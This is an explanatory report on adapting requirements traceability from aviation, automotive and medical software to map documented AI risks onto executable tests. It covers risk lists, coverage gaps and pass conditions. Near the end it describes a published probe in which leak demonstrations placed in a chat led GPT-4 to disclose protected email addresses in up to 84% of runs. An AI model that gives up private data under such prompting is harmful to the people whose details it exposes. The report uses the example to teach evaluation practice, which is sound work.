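# Tracing documented AI risks to the tests that cover them

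## Requirements traceability in safety-critical software and its counterpart in AI

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, legislators and researchers all publish documents that name harms these systems could cause. Most large developers release a *system card* with each new model, a report on its capabilities, its risks and the results of the developer's tests. (The older term is *model card*, and people often use the two interchangeably.) Several developers also publish a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Legislators write risks into statutes, and academic groups and standards bodies compile *risk taxonomies*, which are organised lists of risk categories, usually with definitions. A *documented risk* is any harm or dangerous capability named in one of these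 documents, such as help with making a biological weapon or the leaking of personal data.

Naming a risk is easier than finding out whether a particular model poses it, which requires a test. The kind most useful to outsiders is an *executable test*, which has fixed inputs or tasks, a scoring rule and a stated model version, so that another party with access to the model could run it. An example is a set of five hundred fixed prompts designed to extract private addresses, together with a rule for what counts as a disclosure and the exact name of the model. A system card's statement that experts probed the model and found little of concern may well be true, and it is some evidence, but it is not an executable test because nobody else can repeat the probing.

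Whether an executable test exists for a documented risk is a question with a fairly definite answer. A risk has a *coverage gap* if no test for it meets the standard that the person asking has set. The *coverage rate* is the share of documented risks with at least one test that meets the standard. A risk that looks covered can still have gaps, because most risks come about in more than one way, each called a *mechanism*. For example, a model may leak personal data because it memorised the data in training, or because somebody tricked it into passing on a document that another user had supplied. A test for memorised data doesn't cover the second mechanism.

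Engineers who write software for aircraft, cars and medical devices have faced much the same question for decades. They have a list of things the software must do, a large collection of tests, and a regulator who wants to know whether the tests cover the list. They use *requirements traceability*, which means recording where each requirement came from and which parts of the design, code and tests correspond to it, so that anyone can trace it in either direction.

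### From hazard to test result

*Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) gives a small example from DroneResponse, a system that sends groups of drones on search-and-rescue missions. The hazard is a drone flying into airspace that US regulators have closed, where it could hit an airliner or a medical flight. Safety analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that works down from the hazard to the events that could combine to cause it. One event at the bottom of this tree is a drone using outdated data about restricted airspace.

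To deal with that event, the team required a drone in autonomous mode to fetch restricted-airspace data from LAANC, the US service that supplies it to drone operators (requirement UAV-1387). A design decision sets how often the drone fetches the data, and a source code file implements that decision. An acceptance test checks that the drone does not fly itself into a closed zone. The last link in the chain is the result of running that test on a particular version of the software.

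Each connection in this chain is a *trace link*. In the AI case, a trace link is a recorded connection between one documented risk and one test, along with the reason for the connection. A later change to DroneResponse shows why the reason matters. In the older version, the drone fetched airspace data continuously during flight. The developers replaced this with a check that uses fewer resources, in which the drone fetches the data once whenever it plans a new path. Both designs satisfy the wording of UAV-1387. But a drone that plans its path at noon and never replans could still be flying on noon's data after a zone has closed, which is the fault the requirement was meant to prevent. Both versions might pass an acceptance test in which the zone is already closed at take-off.

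A programmer who sees only the code would see the change as an efficiency gain. A safety analyst can follow the links from the new file to the requirement, and from the requirement to the fault, which gives them a reason to examine the change more closely. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also want the developer to record why the design changed, what the alternatives were and what supports the choice, so that the analyst has more to judge by than the name of a changed file.

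When there are more than a few links, engineers put them in a table called a *traceability matrix*. The matrix below extends the drone example with invented requirements and tests.

| Requirement | Test A: planned route crosses a closed zone | Test B: battery runs low in flight | Test C: camera starts within two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch restricted-airspace data | link | | |
| Return to base when the battery is low | | link | |
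| Report position to the operator every second | | | |

*Forward tracing* means starting from a requirement and reading along its row to find its tests. The third row is empty, so nobody has tested whether the drone reports its position. *Backward tracing* means starting from a test and looking for the requirement behind it. Test C has no requirement, so it may be a waste of effort, or the team may need a fast camera and have forgotten to write that down.

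NASA's traceability rule for its software projects, *SWE-052*, covers both findings. NASA's guidance describes missing tests, extra tests, and "orphans", which are elements with no source. When a project team finds an orphan, it has to discuss whether the element is necessary and, if it is, add the missing source requirement. The guidance also describes an empty cell in the matrix as a sign of trouble. NASA's usual layout has one row for each requirement and one column for each stage of the work (design, code, test procedure), so an empty cell means the requirement never reached that stage. The table above instead sets requirements against individual tests, so most of its cells are empty and harmless, and the warning sign is an entirely empty row or column.

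In a traceability matrix for AI, the rows list documented risks instead of requirements, and the columns list model tests. Forward tracing starts from a risk, such as one in a safety framework, and looks for tests that cover it. Backward tracing starts from a test, a result or an incident and looks for the documented risk it belongs to. If a deployed model harms someone in a way that fits no category in its developer's framework, tracing backward from that incident shows that the framework is missing a risk.

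### What the rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices require

The strictest of the well-known standards is DO-178C, which aviation authorities in the US, Europe and Canada rely on when approving aircraft software. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, and projects must meet more objectives at the levels where that effect is more severe. Some objectives (30 of the 71 at Level A, but only 5 at Level C) require someone other than an item's author to verify it.

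| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, and each condition shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries among those on board | 69 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin | 62 | Every statement |
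| D | Minor: inconvenience or a routine change of flight plan | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Under DO-178C, a project documents traces from each low-level requirement up to the high-level requirement it serves, and down to the lines of source code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines and the results of those tests. A reviewer can use these traces to confirm that tests verify each functional requirement and that a requirement justifies each line of code.

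The last column of the table is for a separate check, *structural coverage analysis*. Engineers write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code. They run these tests while a tool records which parts of the code execute, then examine the parts that did not run. The required detail depends on the level. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the altitude is low and the landing gear is up. At Level C, the tests only need to run the warning line. At Level B, they must produce both outcomes, a warning and no warning. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, meaning the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three cases are enough here: low altitude with the gear up (warning), low altitude with the gear down (no warning), and high altitude with the gear up (no warning).

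Requirement-based tests may fail to reach a piece of code for four reasons. The testers may have missed a case, which they then add. The requirements may omit something useful that the code does. The code may be dead, meaning that it has no purpose, and then the engineers remove it. Or the developers may have deliberately switched it off in this configuration of the product, and then they must show that it stays off. At Level A, the search also covers instructions that the compiler added and that correspond to nothing in the source code.

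Structural coverage analysis starts from the software itself, so it can expose an omission in the list of requirements. A matrix built from requirements and tests can have every row filled even when the software contains a function that appears in neither.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, starts further up, at the hazard. Sahar Kokaly describes its chain in a paper in the workshop proceedings *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017). A manufacturer analyses the hazards and derives safety goals from them. It refines the goals into functional safety requirements, refines these into technical requirements on particular components, and splits the technical requirements between software and hardware. The result is a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle meets each safety goal. Kokaly mentions analyses, expert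 opinion and model checking (an automated search through the states a system can reach) as alternatives to tests, and this flexibility is useful for AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its expectations for medical software in its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software Contained in Medical Devices*, which it replaced in 2023. It asked manufacturers for an analysis linking requirements, design specifications and tests, and linking each identified hazard to the implementation and testing of the measures meant to control it. Rempel's doctoral dissertation, *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016), lists comparable guidelines for railways and spaceflight.

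NASA requires different traceability links for different classes of software. Links from design to code are mandatory only for the three most critical classes. Links from requirements to hazards are also mandatory for the next class down. Links from requirements to their verification and to known defects are mandatory for every class in NASA's table.

All these rules serve two purposes, which Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2015) distinguish in *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, the report of a seminar for traceability researchers and safety engineers. Good links are indirect evidence that a team worked carefully, and direct evidence that it explored particular hazards and dealt with them. Links can serve one purpose without the other, since a team can produce a tidy set the week before an inspection.

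### How far practice falls short

Regulators have long required traceability, but published evidence suggests that manufacturers are not good at it. Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, examined the traceability information in 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for FDA review. They found nine widespread problems, which made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety in good time.

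The seminar report of Cleland-Huang and colleagues describes these deficiencies. Some submissions lacked a whole *trace path*, meaning a required type of connection, such as that between hazards and requirements. Others had the path but lacked individual links, so that a few hazards led to no requirement. Some paths and links were redundant, and two records of the same relationship can contradict each other as soon as somebody updates only one of them. The submissions also contained inconsistencies and links at the wrong level of detail, such as a link from one precise requirement to an entire test report, which tells the reader almost nothing. Almost every submission had serious faults of this sort, though every manufacturer had made some attempt to comply. As a result, the reviewers had great trouble understanding why a given link was there.

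The ten FDA submissions are a small sample, but a second study found similar problems. *Mind the Gap* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2014) examined seven projects from the automotive, aviation, medical and space sectors. It used each sector's guideline to model which types of item need links to which others, then compared that model with the projects' links. None of the seven conformed. However, the projects were largely open-source and were not certified products, so no authority had ever required their developers to add missing links. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when nobody enforces a guideline than of traceability in certified products such as airliner software. That arguably makes it more relevant to AI, where developers still largely decide whether to publish tests.

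In a talk summarised in the seminar report, Jane Cleland-Huang says the gap persists partly because of the certifying bodies, which tend to prescribe links between almost every pair of document types, with weak reasons for each. Engineers do not see the point of so many links and deliver only some of them. The certifiers accept this, so everybody learns that a subset is enough. The tools also help little, because engineers create links by hand, and when somebody edits an item, the software only flags its links as suspect and a person has to review them.

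Poor timing also weakens traceability. According to Rempel, projects seldom plan their traceability and often add it as an afterthought, so important decisions rest on links of doubtful quality. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), an experience report, describes researchers who set out to help a large telecommunications company with its software quality. They needed the links between requirements and test cases, but the company did not have them, and the researchers could not recover most of them afterwards. Automatic methods for recovering links exist, but a person must still judge the results.

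Certification also creates a problem that Rempel describes as the "Big Freeze". Assessment costs so much that companies avoid changing a certified product. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models often. Traceability links decay as a product changes, so a matrix for an AI model starts to go out of date with the first update after it is completed.

There is some evidence that traceability is worth the effort for reasons beyond compliance. Patrick Mäder summarises the two main pieces in the collection by Antoniol and colleagues. One is a controlled experiment in which 71 people carried out real programming tasks on two software projects written by others. Half of the tasks came with traceability links and half without. With links, participants worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The effect is large, but the experiment concerned changing code and did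 not measure whether links help anyone notice a missing test.

The other study, Rempel and Mäder's *Preventing Defects* (2017), examined defects in 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component, the researchers measured how fully the existing links supported the development activity under study, then related this measure to the number of defects. Components with more complete traceability had fewer defects. Mäder's summary reports the effect as significant but does not give its size.

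The study supports the view that complete links and fewer defects go together, but this correlation alone does not establish that the links reduce defects. Careful programmers may both keep good records and write good code. The experiment gives one reason to think that some of the relationship is causal.

Beyond these two, there is much less evidence. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021) surveys 63 relevant papers selected from 31,496 search results. Two thirds of the papers propose a solution without testing it at full scale, and only 23.8% evaluate one in practice. Academic researchers wrote 60 of the 63 without a co-author from industry. Anyone who recommends traceability to AI developers should therefore present it as a sensible discipline with moderate evidence, not as a proven safety measure.

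### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

A traceability matrix for AI lists documented risks instead of requirements and model tests instead of software tests. Its resemblance to the software matrix is partly superficial, and the most important difference is in the rows, which list the risks.

A requirement has a *pass condition*. "Fetch restricted-airspace data in autonomous mode" is specific enough that a tester can watch a drone and decide whether it complied. "The model could help someone to build a biological weapon" has no pass condition. It is a hazard, the item at the top of the chain in the drone example, and in many AI documents the chain more or less stops there. No intermediate requirement states who the person is, what they already know, how much help is too much, or whether help that a library could also provide should count. Whoever writes the test has to decide all of this.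 Two competent teams could decide differently, and their tests could give opposite results for the same model even though both are listed in the matrix under the same risk. A few jurisdictions now require AI developers to assess and report certain risks, but these duties do not supply the missing pass condition.

A trace link in AI has to include more information than one in avionics. A reviewer can often check a link from a precise requirement by reading the requirement and the test. But if the link starts from a broad category of harm, the reviewer also needs to know which mechanism the test covers, for which kind of user, and why a given score would be worrying. Without this explanation, a developer could easily inflate its coverage rate by linking a multiple-choice quiz about virology to "biological weapons" and counting the risk as covered, much as a manufacturer can link a requirement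 to an entire test report.

The second difference is that a model has no counterpart to structural coverage. Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán raised a version of this problem for self-driving cars in the collection by Antoniol and colleagues. Suppose a car must stop for pedestrians crossing the road and uses a neural network to recognise them. In ordinary software, engineers would link this requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A neural network instead consists of numerical weights (hundreds of millions in the systems they had in mind). Engineers cannot review these weights as they review code, and they cannot test the network exhaustively, so it is unclear where the trace should end.

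Borg and colleagues considered three places where the trace could end. The first is a "safety cage", conventional software around the network that keeps its outputs within bounds. The second is inside a version of the network that humans can interpret. The third is the examples used in training and testing, such as a set of one million images of crossing pedestrians. Each has a rough equivalent for today's language models. Filters and monitors around a model are a kind of cage, interpretability researchers try to identify what parts of a network do, and developers can at least inspect training data.

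None of the three provides what structural coverage does. Structural coverage is useful because every piece of code must have a requirement that justifies it, so engineers have to explain any code the tests don't exercise. Testers could count which units of a network become active during a set of tests, and the count might be informative for some purposes, but no unit has a requirement of its own. If a unit stays inactive, testers can't tell from that whether they have missed a dangerous ability or a harmless one. Worse, a general-purpose model has many abilities that nobody specified. Avionics engineers treat an unspecified function as an anomaly and track down its source, whereas in a language model such functions are normal and account for much of the commercial appeal.

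A traceability matrix for an AI model can cover 100% of the documented risks, but there is no independent check that works upwards from the product to reveal risks missing from the list. Open-ended probing by experts and backward tracing from incidents can reveal a few of these omissions, but both are far less systematic than a tool that prints every line of code the tests did not reach.

The third difference is what a passed test shows. Aircraft software is largely deterministic, so the same inputs in the same state give the same output. Engineers can also read the code and see that it treats a range of inputs alike, which lets one test stand for the range. A language model usually draws its answers at random from a distribution, and a small change in the prompt's wording can turn a refusal into compliance. A passed test is therefore one sample of the model's behavior, and testers need statistics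 to draw a conclusion from it.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of prompt with probability $p$, and a tester tries $n$ independent prompts of that kind and sees no harmful answers. The probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which equals 0.05 when $p$ is roughly $3/n$, so the tester can rule out any higher failure rate with 95% confidence. After 300 prompts with no harmful answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million such prompts in a day would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

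Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people send. Someone who wants a harmful answer will keep rephrasing the prompt until it works. Testing ordinary software has a similar limit, since tests can reveal faults but never quite prove their absence. But an avionics engineer can use the structure of the code to argue from a few cases to all of them, which an AI tester mostly cannot do.

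### What carries over to AI

The part of traceability that concerns hazards and evidence seems to apply to AI almost unchanged, and it is also the part that safety engineers value most. In her talk, Cleland-Huang doubted whether the guidelines require the right links. She suggested that it might be better to connect hazards, claims about those hazards and the evidence for the claims, instead of linking every type of document to every other. Source code is not essential to that approach, so it matters much less that a model has none in the relevant sense.

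Forward tracing also carries over to AI, but an empty row supports a much stronger conclusion than a filled one. If a developer names a risk and no executable test for it exists, the row is empty regardless of any disagreement about statistics or pass conditions. A filled row means only that somebody has tested some version of the risk, on some model, with a result that still needs interpretation. A low coverage rate is therefore stronger evidence of neglect than a high one is of safety.

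Some of the simpler practices apply to AI unchanged. NASA advises projects to start the matrix at the beginning of the project, give every requirement a unique identifier, list it only once, include its text as well as its number, and make a named person responsible for upkeep. AI risks need these practices at least as much, because a single harm may appear under several names in several documents, and an auditor who enters it three times will get the wrong coverage rate. Following the drone example, a link should also record which version of the model the test ran on, because a result for one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

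ISO 26262's broad view of evidence is also worth borrowing. For some risks, a test may be impossible, dangerous to publish or not ready, and a developer may instead have an expert assessment or an analysis of the safeguards. In a matrix that records only whether a risk is linked to a test, that developer would look the same as one who had done nothing. A *gap register* avoids this by listing each known coverage gap with the reason for it, the person responsible, any other evidence and the date of its next review.

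## Listing the risks that have been documented

Each row of the traceability matrix is a documented risk. An avionics team writes its own requirements, but an auditor of AI models has to compile the risks from documents that other people wrote for other purposes. The auditor's choices about which risks to include affect every later figure, since the number of rows is the denominator of the coverage rate. It helps to write down the rules for inclusion before searching for tests, because someone who already knows which risks lack a test will easily find reasons to leave them out.

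### Four lists of very different lengths

Existing lists of AI risks range from four entries to more than 1,700. The shortest is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary but whose followers are presumed to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the Code identifies four "systemic risks" by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

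Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must also look for other systemic risks. Under the Act's definition, which the code uses, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. To find these risks, developers consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do, such as hallucinate) and its affordances (what it has access to, such as tools). These are sources of risk rather than harms, so they fit better as mechanisms beneath a row than as rows of their own. For example, an ability to deceive people could contribute to both manipulation and loss of control, so a separate row for it would count the same danger again.

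NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists 12 risk areas in the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024). *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists 314 risks, grouped into 45 categories, then 16 broader ones, then four. The benchmark *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the same taxonomy. The longest list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues compiled from other people's taxonomies and still update.

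| List | Entries | Origin of the entries | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union Code of Practice | 4 by default, plus any others the developer identifies | Code written to support the AI Act | Cyber offence |
| NIST AI 600-1 | 12 | US government institute, after public consultation | Data privacy |
| AIR 2024 | 314 | 8 government and 16 company policies | Malware |
| MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery and colleagues) | 1,725 in the March 2026 version | 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks | Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information |

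The same risks recur among the repository's 1,725 entries, under many names and at several levels of detail, because Slattery and colleagues copied both the categories and the sub-categories of each source as the original authors presented them. They then sorted 1,506 of the entries into 24 subdomains. An auditor could use the subdomains as a first set of rows and search the full database to see how others have worded a risk.

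### Choosing the documents

The choice of documents depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a developer tests for the dangers it has itself described needs little more than that developer's safety framework and system cards. Outside lists are needed to check whether anybody tests for the dangers that governments and researchers have described. An auditor who pools the two sets of documents gets a coverage rate that can't be used to answer either question.

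Anyone who borrows a published list also inherits its exclusions. AIR 2024 uses companies' acceptable-use policies but not their safety frameworks, because risks that companies forbid by contract are easiest to compare with legal prohibitions. It also omits policies from Microsoft, Amazon and others as too general. The resulting list probably gives more weight to what users might do with a model than to what a model might do by itself. Slattery and colleagues excluded any document about a single sector or a single category of risk, so an auditor of a medical chatbot would have to add the specialist literature.

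Most model cards don't mention risks, although they are a natural place to start because each one belongs to a particular model. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses a July 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, where 461,181 of 765,973 models had a card. An automatic search for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects found them in only 64,116 cards, or 13.9%.

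The arithmetic is right, but "mention" is imprecise because the search relied on section headings. It could miss a card that warned of bias under some other heading, and it would count a card with a suitable heading but no real content beneath it. The second problem does occur, since the researchers found individual risks in only 215 of the 267 most downloaded cards with distinct risk sections.

Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the risk sections exactly duplicated another card's. Only 2,672 were distinct, equal to about 0.6% of all the cards, compared with the 14% that have a risk section. Some of this copying is reasonable, since a model fine-tuned from another often shares its biases. But a copied section is poor evidence that anyone considered the new model's risks. The count also covers every kind of uploader, so we can infer little from it about the long system cards that the largest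 developers publish.

### Passing mentions and crowded sentences

AIR 2024 gave half a point to a category that a policy mentioned without elaboration, for example by including "privacy" in a list of concerns and never returning to it. Half points are a sensible way to compare policies, but they don't suit a matrix, where a row either has a suitable test or lacks one.

Slattery and colleagues were stricter when they classified their entries by cause. They define an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI, and they discarded 87 entries that did not fit. One source had listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. They also found some entries too broad to classify, such as damage to political and economic institutions.

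A workable rule is to create a row only if a reader can tell from the document what might go wrong and how the AI system would be involved. Vaguer mentions go on a separate list. The auditor can then report how many there are, and a developer can't raise its coverage rate by describing risks too vaguely to test.

Other sentences have the opposite problem and contain several risks. Rao and colleagues split such text into short entries, each with a verb, an object and, where useful, an explanation. One of their examples is the card for flan-t5-large, a text-generation model from Google. In their summary, the card includes a warning about biases in training data and harmful, inappropriate or explicit content. Their format would split this warning into three entries.

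| Entry | Risk | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| F-1 | Reproduces biases present in its training data | Biased data is a cause; the entry has to describe what the model does |
| F-2 | Generates explicit content | A tester can define this separately from other harmful content |
| F-3 | Generates harmful or inappropriate content | The two adjectives overlap too much to separate without asking the developer |

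Rao and colleagues' software, which draws on similar models' cards and reports of real incidents, listed further possible risks for flan-t5-large, including misinformation and malicious use. These may well be relevant, but flan-t5-large's own card doesn't document them, so they belong in a matrix of the model's possible dangers rather than one showing whether Google tested the risks it documented.

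### Splitting and merging

Once the risks are listed, someone has to decide how finely to divide them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) offers a practical rule. Eticas is an auditing company, and each of the taxonomy's 70 subcategories is meant to match a single test protocol. The taxonomy splits a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together.

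NIST's "information security" area, for example, needs to be split because it includes two risks that require different tests. A model could help people hack other systems, which a tester would measure by giving it hacking tasks. Attackers could also compromise the model or its training data, which a tester would measure by attacking the model. If both risks shared one row, either test would make the whole area look covered.

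Merging risks is more contentious. OpenAI's policy banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a professional's review, and Google's policy for its Gemma models banned unlicensed professional practice. AIR 2024 merged the fields that overlapped, despite the different wording, but kept accounting and government services as separate risks because no other developer's policy included them. This produced five rows. The Eticas rule might produce only one, since a single set of questions could probably cover all five fields. AIR 2024's approach preserves the link to the policy text, which matters to a lawyer, but the Eticas approach suits the person planning the tests.

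The Eticas rule has a drawback for counting gaps because it shapes the list around existing test methods, and the risks of most interest here are those that nobody has a method for yet. One remedy is to use the rule to split entries, but to merge two entries only when they describe the same harm. The choice matters because a coarser list tends to give a higher coverage rate.

Harms should be matched by definition rather than by label. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking sensitive training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. Many lists also mix different kinds of entries. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of "dataset bias", which is a mechanism, "discriminatory outcomes", which is a harm, and "lack of team diversity", which is a root cause. Only the harm needs its own row. The mechanism goes beneath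 it, and the root cause belongs in the auditor's recommendations.

Some overlap will remain under any rule. NIST suggests a way to group its 12 areas into technical failures, misuse and societal risks, and data privacy appears in all three. An auditor can give such a risk one row and note the other groups it belongs to, much as the repository assigned each entry to its most relevant subdomain. These decisions involve judgment. One reviewer classified each repository entry, with team discussion where needed, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that doing this in duplicate would reduce the risk of bias or error. If two people merged the entries independently and kept the original wording beside each merged row, others could see where their judgments differed.

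### Finding what the list lacks

A carefully merged list can still omit a whole category. Many taxonomies come with a *crosswalk*, a table that shows where each of their categories appears in other frameworks. Eticas publishes one for 18 frameworks. A crosswalk helps readers translate between frameworks, but it cannot reveal a category missing from the taxonomy it starts from, because its rows are that taxonomy's own categories.

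In a *completeness check*, researchers start from an outside list of risks and look for a counterpart to each entry in their own list. Galdon Clavell and colleagues did this with NIST AI 600-1, which they chose because it is short, authoritative, independent of their company and, like their taxonomy, organised by type of risk. Their taxonomy covered seven of the 12 areas directly and four partly, but had no category for the remaining one, intellectual property.

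The taxonomy includes leaks of confidential or proprietary information, but they chose not to stretch an existing category to cover copyright and patent questions, which they consider outside what a system audit can measure. That seems a little too quick, because although a court decides whether an output infringes copyright, a tester could count how often a model reproduces long passages of protected books. Still, they reported the gap openly in a check of their own product, so users of the taxonomy know to look elsewhere for tests of these risks.

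The result depends heavily on the choice of outside list. NIST included only risks that had empirical evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. A taxonomy could therefore match all 12 of NIST's areas and still have no row for a model that evades human oversight. Eticas has a category for AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, and found no counterpart for it in NIST's document.

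Checking against several lists with different origins is safer than relying on one. The 24 subdomains of the MIT repository make a good second checklist because they combine many sources. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework touched on only eight of them, and the most comprehensive on 20. Only 7% of frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% included the welfare of AI systems themselves.

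Developers' own safety frameworks are narrower still, partly by design. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after pledging to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, and three companies scored 7%.

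The 16% score reflects which risks a typical framework lists, whether the company commits to searching for unfamiliar risks, and whether it works out how a risk could lead to harm. It therefore can't be read as the share of risks listed. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. A framework that combined the best practice of all 12 companies on every criterion would score only 47%.

Nine of the 12 companies track between two and four risk domains, mostly drawn from CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A short list is defensible in a policy meant for catastrophes, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying exclusions. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.) OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as that it must be plausible, measurable and severe, without explaining why the risks they left out fail those criteria.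 Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models because it considers research on their likelihood methodologically immature.

If a company gives a reason for excluding a risk, as Cohere does, an auditor can record it in the gap register even if they disagree with it. Without a reason, the auditor can't tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight. The frameworks also give little reason to expect companies to correct their lists, since no company scored above 10% on having a process for identifying new kinds of risk.

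### Fixing the versions

All these documents change, sometimes within months. AI Frontiers reported in July 2025 that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four of the EU Code's default risks. Stelling and colleagues later found that Google DeepMind's framework covered all four. These findings can both be true because the company issued version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. Documents can also become less detailed. OpenAI's 2023 usage policy described security and operational risks in detail, but its 2024 replacement mentioned system security only briefly. Anyone who checks OpenAI's tests against its usage policy therefore has to choose which version to use.

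The simplest precaution is to record the version and date of every source, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) does when it compares five companies' frameworks with the EU Code. SaferAI's scores for Anthropic, for example, apply to version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions. Without a change log from the company, outsiders struggle to tell a considered revision from a retreat, but an auditor who has saved the older text can at least see which risks the company dropped.

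Each row needs a unique identifier and full text, as NASA advises for requirements, plus the document, version and page it came from and a note of any merging. When a source changes, the auditor issues a new version of the list and keeps the retired rows. Galdon Clavell and colleagues follow this practice at Eticas. When they broadened their entry for leaks of personal data to cover all sensitive information, they kept the old identifier as a redirect to the new entry. An audit that used the old definition stays tied to the version in force at the time.

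## Turning a named risk into an executable test

An entry on the finished list, such as "leaks personal data", isn't specific enough to test. The tester still has to decide whose data the model might leak, how the model got the data, who is asking, and how much leaking is too much.

Software testers face a milder form of this problem when customers write requirements in ordinary prose. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Orimoloye and Reza, 2026) gives the example of a system that must display an error message when a user enters an invalid phone number. A tester can split this into an actor (the user), a precondition (say, an open form), an action (entering the number) and an expected result (the message). A documented risk usually describes only a bad result, so the tester has to add the rest. Software can help with the splitting, but none of the approaches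 in the 26 studies the paper reviewed met all six of its quality criteria, which include handling ambiguous wording and keeping each test traceable to its requirement, so a person still has to compare the test with the risk.

A usable pass condition needs detail, as an example from automated driving shows. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) starts with a requirement that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. A car could meet this requirement and still cause a crash. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. This specifies who could be harmed, in what circumstances, what to measure and the limit.

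### From mechanism to verdict

Going from a named risk to a verdict takes six decisions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish one complete example of testing for personal data leakage, from their auditing work at Eticas. The table fits that example to the six decisions.

| Step | What the tester decides | Eticas example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | The model reveals an email address that somebody put into the conversation |
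| Triggering conditions | The circumstances to test | The conversation contains no, one or three demonstrations of leaking |
| Probe | The procedure that creates those circumstances | Ask repeatedly for one person's address |
| Metric | What to count | The share of runs in which the address appears in the answer |
| Threshold | Which values are worrying, and how much | Bands that convert the share into a severity from 0 to 5 |
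| Verdict | The conclusion for this risk | A grade from A to E, set by the highest severity |

For this example, Eticas used published results from *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a large set of tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instead of querying a model itself. The results are for GPT-4-0314, an outdated version from March 2023, so they illustrate the method but do not show how current models perform.

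Wang and colleagues instructed the model to protect personal information, placed people's private details in the chat history and then asked for one person's details. They took names and email addresses from the public Enron email collection and generated most other details, such as phone numbers and passwords, at random. They tested 18 types of personal data, with 100 runs for each type in each setting. In some settings, the conversation also contained demonstrations, which are short worked examples that showed either a refusal or an answer revealing the private detail.

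GPT-4 disclosed nothing when it saw no demonstrations or only refusals, but demonstrations of leaking changed its behaviour sharply, as these results for email addresses show.

| Demonstrations of leaking | Addresses disclosed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity is 5, which gives the worst grade, E. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also add the label "systemic" because two of the three results have a severity of at least 3, so the failure is not an outlier.

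A hundred runs leave some uncertainty. If the runs were independent, the true rate behind the 0% result could be as high as 3%, and the rate behind the 51% result probably lies between 41% and 61%. Severity 5 begins at 60%, so the 51% result could belong in either of the top two bands. The grade does not depend on that result, because 84% is well above 60%.

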